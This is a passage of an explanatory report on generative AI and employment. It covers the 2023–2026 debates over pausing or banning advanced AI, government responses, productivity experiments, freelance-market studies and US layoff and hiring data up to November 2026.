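Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for two decades that AI might destroy humanity, refused to sign the letter because he thought the institute asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the problem was what would happen once AI became smarter than people, not "human-competitive" AI. He expected that building such AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth.

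He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a limit on training compute that would fall over time, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not discuss unemployment. If he is right that AGI would cause human extinction, its effect on wages hardly matters.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the institute had conflated the risk of extinction with other safety concerns. The two can require different policies. An AI that obeys its owners perfectly might pose little risk of extinction and still put most people out of work, and better safety research could speed up job losses by making employers more willing to trust AI.

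On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Neither the statement nor the press release mentioned jobs. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks.

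The Center for AI Safety said it kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short to help people voice concern about the most severe risks. The brevity probably also helped to win signatures. Altman had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped his company from training its next model, but he did sign the May statement, which committed him to nothing in particular. A clause on mass unemployment would have been harder to agree on, because many economists doubted it would happen and the laboratories were selling AI partly as a way to save labour.

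### The cost of a pause

Other critics thought the institute was too pessimistic. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, had argued that week that generative AI could end half a century of weak US productivity growth. In *No to the AI Pause* (2023), he asked how the COVID-19 pandemic might have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. He mainly feared that a temporary pause would become permanent and humanity would never build AGI.

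In an interview for the same piece, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared fears of AI with earlier panics over gas lighting, railways and electricity. He said that people who stood to lose money from AI would use the law to protect themselves, for example by demanding taxes on robots. He criticised "pro-human biases" in the law, such as rules that only a person may write prescriptions even when an AI can do so just as well. Susskind and Korinek had discussed such rules as one way some paid work might survive, but Castro thought they deprived patients and customers of better services.

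Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, expected the six-month pause to slow useful innovation and achieve little. In *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* (2023), he called AGI a "decades-long journey", on which six months would hardly matter. He also thought only governments could enforce a pause, and that their intervention would damage competition. Others doubted that China would stop. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes the investor Daniel Petre as saying there was "no way" it would. The institute answered in its FAQs that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

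A six-month pause would have had a modest economic cost. Even under the optimistic growth forecast of Hatzius and colleagues, delaying AI's whole effect by half a year would leave output only about 0.75 per cent lower for as long as the boom lasted. The pause would have cost less than that, because companies could have kept adopting GPT-4. It would also have gained workers little time. The stakes would have been high only if the pause had lasted much longer, as Pethokoukis feared and Yudkowsky wanted.

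### Washington and Bletchley

Governments responded to fears about job losses mostly by studying the issue and promising training. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers.

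The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows how easily people confused the fear of job losses with the fear of human extinction. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that "you may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

Altman did not correct him and replied that AI would have a significant effect on jobs, though one that was hard to predict. He expected far better jobs afterwards. He said that GPT-4 was "good at doing tasks, not jobs", but he also thought it would automate some jobs entirely. He thought softening the effects would be mostly up to government. Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had still not said what it was. Altman replied that he feared his industry could do significant harm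 to the world.

Altman's remarks about GPT-4 were reasonable, but Blumenthal had asked about the long term. A system that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would do far more than help people with tasks. Marcus said that jobs had always reappeared in the past, but that "past performance history is not a guarantee of the future". He expected AGI to eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years.

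Montgomery said that AI would change every job and that some would "transition away". She described IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Two weeks earlier, IBM's chief executive had forecast that AI could replace thousands of the company's back-office jobs. Altman suggested licences and tests for the most capable models, Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. None of the three opening statements contained a proposal for workers who lose their jobs.

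President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that included a section on supporting workers. He told his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Department of Labor to examine how well existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could help people who lost their jobs to AI. The department also had to publish good practices for employers and remind those using AI to monitor staff that they still had to pay for all hours worked.

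The advisers and the department published reports and guidance in 2024, but the good practices were voluntary, so an employer that replaced its staff with AI had no new duty towards them. The order was stricter about safety, requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 revived part of the research by proposing a new hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effect on jobs.

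Two days after Biden signed the order, Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models, and especially on misuse and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration about these risks. The declaration listed employment among the areas of life where AI was already in use but did not mention job losses. But a discussion paper the British government published before the summit had a section on disruption to the labour market.

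Unions were unhappy with the agenda and the guest list, which included AI companies but left out most of the unions. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and the American union federation AFL-CIO, wrote to Sunak just before the summit. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They listed "being fired from your job by algorithm" among the present harms. They made much the same argument as Bender and her co-authors.

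### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, stricter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that companies could develop superintelligence safely. The statement's list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with extinction.

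The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Daron Acemoglu. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, objected to companies racing towards AI "designed to replace people", as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

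The second condition gives jobs a role they did not have in 2023. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it because it would leave them without work. The signers did not say how to measure public consent, or whether one country's consent would be enough for the rest.

The institute also published a US poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent would include people who were undecided or wanted fast but regulated development. The 64 per cent is a fairer measure, though the poll was published by a group campaigning for the ban.

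Even a perfectly enforced ban could leave most office workers at risk of losing their jobs to AI, because replacing a clerk does not require a superintelligence. The table shows how the proposals would have applied to a hypothetical AI that does ordinary office work as well as an average employee, for less money, but is no better than human experts at anything.

| Proposal | AI it concerned | Would it stop this AI? |
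|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | For six months, if the company had not finished training it |
| Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | All large training runs | Yes, unless training needed little computing power |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI that could cause extinction | No, it proposed no ban |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | No |

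A ban would matter more in Korinek's worst scenarios, in which AI takes over the new work as well as the old. Even in those scenarios, an AI slightly below the banned level could be cheap enough to push wages very low.

### "We Must Act Now"

Economists released their own statement on 13 July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by its release. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

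The signers wrote that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. They wanted economists, governments and technology companies to study the economics of such AI and build institutions to steer it towards complementing people.

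Most members of the 2023 CfM-CEPR panel expected AI to have no effect on unemployment, but the 2026 statement contradicts them less than it seems to. The panel members forecast what would happen, while the signers said only what could happen, and an economist who thinks mass displacement unlikely can still want to prepare for it. Tyler Cowen, who had strongly opposed the pause in 2023, signed the statement, which did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

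Acemoglu's own view had changed more clearly. In 2024 he had calculated that AI would affect less than a twentieth of the economy's tasks in ten years. He later told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that he thought AI would likely displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts tasks and the other jobs, but he was plainly more worried. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, also reports that recent advances had made Acemoglu more concerned about near-term disruption.

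John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and he thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, also stressed how little anyone knew. "We are driving in the fog," he said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), but concluded that this was the right time for a coordinated effort to understand what was happening.

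Cochrane is probably right that officials in 1800 would have steered the design of new machines badly. But when the British state punished machine-breakers, it took a side on who would bear the losses from the machines' use. Korinek answers caution like Cochrane's by arguing that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence of job losses will have little time left to respond. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, waiting is much less risky and Cochrane's caution makes more sense.

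The signers agreed on a short text that left out a large disagreement among them about AGI. Acemoglu wrote on X that the current focus on AGI "is, in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that steering AI had to mean changing direction. The chief economist of OpenAI, whose charter made AGI its mission, signed the same statement.

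## Whether AI replaces workers or helps them: the experiments

Most people in the debate agree that generative AI can speed up many tasks, but they disagree about how employers will respond, because a company whose staff work faster can either sell more or employ fewer people. By the end of 2023, several experiments had measured the gain in speed. There was much less evidence on how employers responded, and the best of it came from a freelance website.

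### Four early experiments

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They randomly chose 45 to receive GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. All 95 could earn more by finishing sooner.

The next experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, was about writing. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 graduates in jobs such as marketing and management. Each first wrote a short piece, such as a press release or a delicate email, without help. Half could then use ChatGPT for a second task. Professionals from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

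*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, that suggested replies during customer chats. Some agents received it earlier than others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of the four, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About two-thirds of them had access to the April 2023 version of GPT-4. In one half of the trial, consultants invented a shoe and planned its launch, which suited GPT-4 well. In the other half, they advised an imaginary company on which of its brands could grow most, a problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without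 careful guidance.

| Study | Effect of AI on speed | Effect on quality | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, programmers | 56% less time | Not assessed | Probably the less experienced |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | 40% less time | Grades 18% higher | Weaker writers, in quality |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 15% more problems solved per hour | Little change on average | Less skilled agents (30% more) |
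| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe launch | 25% less time | Grades about 32% higher | The weaker half |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, brand problem | 18–30% less time | Correct answers fell from 84.5% to 60–71% | – |

These figures are out of date as measurements of AI, because the models were far weaker than those of 2026. The figure for programmers was also imprecise, since the true saving could have been anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent of the time, and output per hour could therefore have risen by as little as a quarter or as much as ninefold. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. But the experiments are still useful evidence of how people behave when they get such a tool.

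### What the people contributed

In customer support, the assistant helped people learn. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived. Fewer new agents quit. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI at Work* is therefore a good example of the augmentation that Brynjolfsson had called for in "The Turing Trap". But he and his co-authors had no data on wages or hiring, and they warned that firms might later develop AI that replaced the agents altogether.

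Noy and Zhang's experiment is harder to classify. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had handed in its first answer unedited. Most of those who edited spent no more than two minutes doing so after pasting in the text. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. So people finished much sooner, but contributed almost nothing that the graders could detect. An employer could see that as a reason to give the writer more work or to do without the writer.

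Real jobs usually require more than the short writing tasks Noy and Zhang chose, which needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. When they contacted the participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know their customers or products. That lack of knowledge protects workers less now that companies can connect AI to their own files.

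AI made consultants worse at the brand problem, which needed human judgement. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interview notes included details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71 per cent of those given GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those also given a short introduction to using it well. Yet the AI users' advice scored higher for coherence, so a manager who read only the final recommendation might have preferred a wrong answer.

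Dell'Acqua and colleagues' result shows that keeping a person in charge of an AI is not enough to catch its mistakes. It is not a measure of how often AI misled consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Newer models can also do much that GPT-4 could not.

### Why faster work can mean more jobs or fewer

When AI speeds up work, the effect on employment depends partly on how much more customers buy as prices fall, as was true for the weavers Bessen studied. Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming might grow enormously if it became cheaper, but were less sure about advertising.

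Suppose 100 people write all the product descriptions that a country's online shops buy, and AI cuts the time for each description by 40 per cent. The shops' existing orders would then need only 60 writers. Let *p* be the new price as a fraction of the old one, and let *e* again be the price elasticity of demand. Then

writers needed = 100 × 0.6 × p^(−e)

| How strongly shops respond to price | Price falls 40% | Price falls 20% |
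|---|---|---|
| Weakly (e = 0.5) | 77 writers | 67 writers |
| Strongly (e = 1.5) | 129 writers | 84 writers |

If the writers' employers pass the whole saving on to the shops, the tool eliminates 23 jobs when demand responds weakly and creates 29 when it responds strongly. If they keep half as profit, jobs disappear in both cases, and demand would need an elasticity of about 2.3 to keep all 100 writers employed. An experiment that measures only the 40 per cent saving in time can't distinguish between these outcomes.

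Freelancers have a different problem, because their clients can also use AI and know how quickly the work now gets done. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, although they generally thought it would replace other people rather than them. The researcher concludes that when clients use the same tools, "the faster time becomes the basis for the price". Each order then pays less, though the lower price may bring in more orders.

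### What clients did after ChatGPT

The freelance website Upwork provided the first good evidence of how buyers of work responded to generative AI. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers there from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs the writers and editors got each month fell by 2 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Designers and artists had similar losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

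These losses were small in dollar terms, since the average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on the site, and 5.2 per cent of that is roughly $10. But the writers' losses appeared within five months of the release of a free chatbot much less capable than today's.

A good record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best lost the most. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, each additional 1 per cent in past earnings was associated with a further 1.7 per cent fall in monthly income. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5.2 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The direction also fits the earlier experiments, because if ChatGPT helps a mediocre writer produce work almost as good as an expert's, clients have less reason to pay extra for the expert. A tool that reduces inequality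 within a company can do so partly by making its best workers' skills less valuable.

The true loss could be larger or smaller than Hui and colleagues estimated. They could see only freelancers who still had active profiles in April 2023, so they missed those who had already given up. But if clients used the money they saved to buy other services on Upwork, the comparison group would have gained, making the writers' relative loss look larger. Hui and colleagues also could not see whether the writers found work elsewhere.

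Upwork's clients can also change their minds faster than most employers. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). In an article for Brookings, an American think tank, he and a co-author pointed out that employees have more rigid contracts and do a mix of tasks, only some of which AI can take over. Freelancers' losses may therefore be an early sign of what will happen to employees, or they may be limited to work that clients buy one task at a time.

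Later research has generally confirmed the losses. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises several studies that found lower demand or earnings in easily automated freelance work such as writing and translation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes more varied results from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell most for short writing and translation jobs. In work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, skilled freelancers found more work while beginners found less. Beginners had gained most in the early experiments, but a tool that helps beginners do a task can also give clients less reason to hire them.

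Businesses that replaced freelancers often saved most of the cost. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the firms most exposed to AI spent only about 3 cents on it for each dollar they stopped spending on labour. By contrast, Acemoglu and Johnson's "so-so automation" barely saves money. The firms could support jobs elsewhere by using the remaining 97 cents to lower prices or hire other people. The paper acknowledges that these savings don't show that total employment fell.

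There is also some demand for new kinds of freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report from OpenAI and Upwork, compares job advertisements from the same month and for the same type of work. Those related to AI had fixed budgets about 52 per cent larger than the others, and they more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. Both companies benefit when such work looks promising. Clients' total spending on freelancers could also have fallen even if budgets for some projects were larger.

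### What happened when programmers doubled their output

The evidence on programming has changed quickly because the tools have. METR (2026) found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower between February and June 2025, but that result is now out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 but judged its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but could not say by how much (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

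Studies of ordinary work suggest large gains. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers submitted about 40 per cent more code changes in the weeks when they used Copilot most. The researchers adjusted for time spent coding, because people may use AI more in busier weeks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer gave developers a year, starting in June 2025, to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. The average developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

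He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by about 46 per cent. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive developers choose to use AI more. The gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it was keen on AI and had plenty of new code.

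These figures show no sign that the company used the gain to employ fewer programmers. Its total code changes rose 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were contributing code. Some of them may have been managers who had written little code before. Unless the company publishes its staff numbers and pay data, outsiders cannot know how many jobs it added or avoided adding.

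Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by automating this work too. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although that measure can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

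People who expect AI to help workers rather than replace them often argue that someone will have to check its output. At this company, checking created more work for people at first, but the company then gave much of that work to AI.

### More code, but not more use

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then measured the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

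| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Bundles of saved code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may have other causes. The decline from 180 to 30 per cent is more informative, because it shows how little of the extra code became finished products. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that code is a poor substitute for that work. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work.

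A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human work on it, with both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Then

finished output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code and the human work stays the same, finished output rises by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. On this estimate, companies that want much more software still need more human work, and the people who do it become more valuable. But the estimate describes how companies worked with the AI of 2022 to 2026. If AI takes over more of the later stages, as it did with code review at the company studied by He and colleagues, the 26 per cent limit will rise.

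Demand may be a harder limit. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps were poor or people had not yet found them. For programmers, this resembles the weak response in the example of the 100 writers, because more supply did not lead to more use. But app stores leave out software that companies write for themselves, and demand for that may be much stronger.

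### What evidence would settle it

In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that companies expected AI to reduce overall employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs. But the amount of work will depend on customers' decisions, which executives are less able to predict than their own.

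A better test would give a new AI tool to companies in randomly chosen towns several months or years before companies in other towns. It would need to cover whole local markets, so that it also counted jobs lost at rival companies. Researchers would have to record prices, how much customers buy, and the hours and pay of everyone in the industry, including freelancers, and follow people who lost their jobs. If AI mainly helps workers, prices should fall and sales should grow enough to maintain total hours and pay. If it mainly replaces them, output could rise while hours or pay fell, and many of those who lost their jobs would earn less in their next one.

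Such a trial would be difficult to run now, since METR could not find enough developers willing to work without AI on even some of their tasks. Companies could more easily choose at random who gets each new model first. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as AI improves, because a result for AI that writes a first draft might not apply to AI that also checks the draft and sends it to the customer.

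## Whether exposed jobs disappeared: employment since late 2022

Nobody has run a trial of AI's effect on employment, so the evidence comes from layoff announcements, payroll records and household surveys. It shows no mass unemployment from AI in the United States up to November 2026. Economists disagree about whether AI has had the smaller effect of making it harder to get hired, especially for young people.

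### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm companies hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs, produced the earliest figures. Every month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. In May 2023 it listed AI as a reason for the first time, for 3,900 of that month's 80,089 cuts.

From 2023 through the end of November 2026, employers attributed 214,218 announced job cuts to AI, two-thirds of them in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The spring peak came in May, when employers blamed AI for nearly 40 per cent of all cuts, according to IANS's *AI Becomes Top Cause of US Job Cuts in 2026* (2026).

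| Period | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 3,900 | 5% |
| May 2026 | about 38,000 | nearly 40% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

These figures rise and fall too much to reflect the pace at which AI took over people's work. A few large companies probably account for most of the swings. Challenger also counts a cut when the company announces it, even if the jobs will last for years. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

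Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in job cuts. Investors may welcome a company that says it is automating and punish one that admits to weak sales or hiring too many people. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can also blame AI, even though no machine has taken over their work. Marc Andreessen said in 2026 that AI was a convenient scapegoat, because until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting (quoted in Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*). Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, overstated his case, because AI had already replaced some of IBM's human resources staff by then.

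The count also misses much of AI's possible effect on jobs. An employer that fears bad publicity can call a cut "restructuring", and small firms rarely announce layoffs. The count leaves out freelancers who lose clients and companies that stop hiring, as IBM said in 2023 that it would for some jobs.

Even if every employer gave its true reason, AI would account for a small share of layoffs. Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 announced cuts a month to AI in 2026, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from the government, which had announced very large cuts the year before, so the drop is little evidence about AI.

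The mix of employers citing AI may matter more than the total. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that those citing it in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, "not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

### Low unemployment and little hiring

The US unemployment rate rose from 3.6 per cent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the latest month available. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is far from the mass unemployment that people feared.

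The unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it fell in November while employers were cutting jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The participation rate slipped to 61.8 per cent.

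Some of these people retired, and some may have given up looking. Immigration also affects the unemployment rate. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month over three months. He said this was enough to keep unemployment from rising because there was almost no net immigration. If the workforce had grown as it did in 2023, the same number of new jobs would have left more people unemployed.

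Carl Weinberg, of the research firm High Frequency Economics, took the report as a sign that the economy was very strong. He thought it could not add many jobs because nearly everyone who wanted one already had one. But if employers were competing hard for scarce workers, wages should have been rising quickly. Rainey reports that hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year, less than the 3.7 per cent rise in prices.

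Employers are laying off few people and hiring few. Lichtenberg reports that in September 2026 they laid off 1 per cent of their staff and hired the equivalent of 3.4 per cent. In early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000, the lowest on record. Graduates looking for a first job can't usually claim the benefit, so the claims figures don't measure how they are doing.

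Slow hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. Let *s* be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment settles at the level where the two flows are equal, which is

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 per cent of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 3.8 per cent. If only 20 per cent find one, it settles at 4.8 per cent, and the average search lasts five months instead of four. Employers dismiss workers at the same rate in both cases, so a count of layoffs like Challenger's would not show the change.

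### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from the monthly records of ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six American workers. Economists at Stanford University used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which was first published in August 2025 and has been updated since. In the November 2025 version, they estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other jobs, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a loss of customers.

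By June 2026 the gap had widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, divided occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore at 89 per cent of its starting level, when it would have been at 110 per cent if it had kept pace:

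1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. Almost half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no widespread displacement across the economy.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer, not by dismissing more. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they mostly use it to assist workers. The economists also distinguish textbook knowledge, such as how to write a database query, from knowledge gained through practice, such as which change broke the billing system last spring. Employment fell for young people in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge and rose for experienced workers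 in occupations that depend on practical knowledge.

AI has barely affected base pay. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, also found that wages in exposed industries were not falling. This is consistent with AI replacing some of what beginners do while leaving experienced staff as valuable as before, but hard to reconcile with a fall in demand for everyone in those jobs.

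Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, because exposed jobs employ many graduates and anything that hurts graduates will look like an effect of exposure. Some of the gap was visible before many people used generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, the estimates that allow for changes in a whole firm's hiring still have the same direction but depend more on the choice of method. This weakens the 16 per cent figure from 2025, which came from that kind of estimate.

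Other researchers have found mixed results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found falling employment among junior staff. Tucker, using government records, found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although part of that trend may have begun earlier. The update also reports that Johnston and Makridis found that more exposed sectors had gained jobs up to 2024. This contradicts the Stanford economists less than it first seems to, because a sector can gain jobs overall while hiring fewer beginners.

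Job advertisements show more directly what employers want. Dodini and Smith analysed millions of them in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* and found that generative AI was changing the demand for labour in Texas. Two-thirds of the Texan firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 per cent two years before. Smith concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026) that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

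### People who take longer to find work

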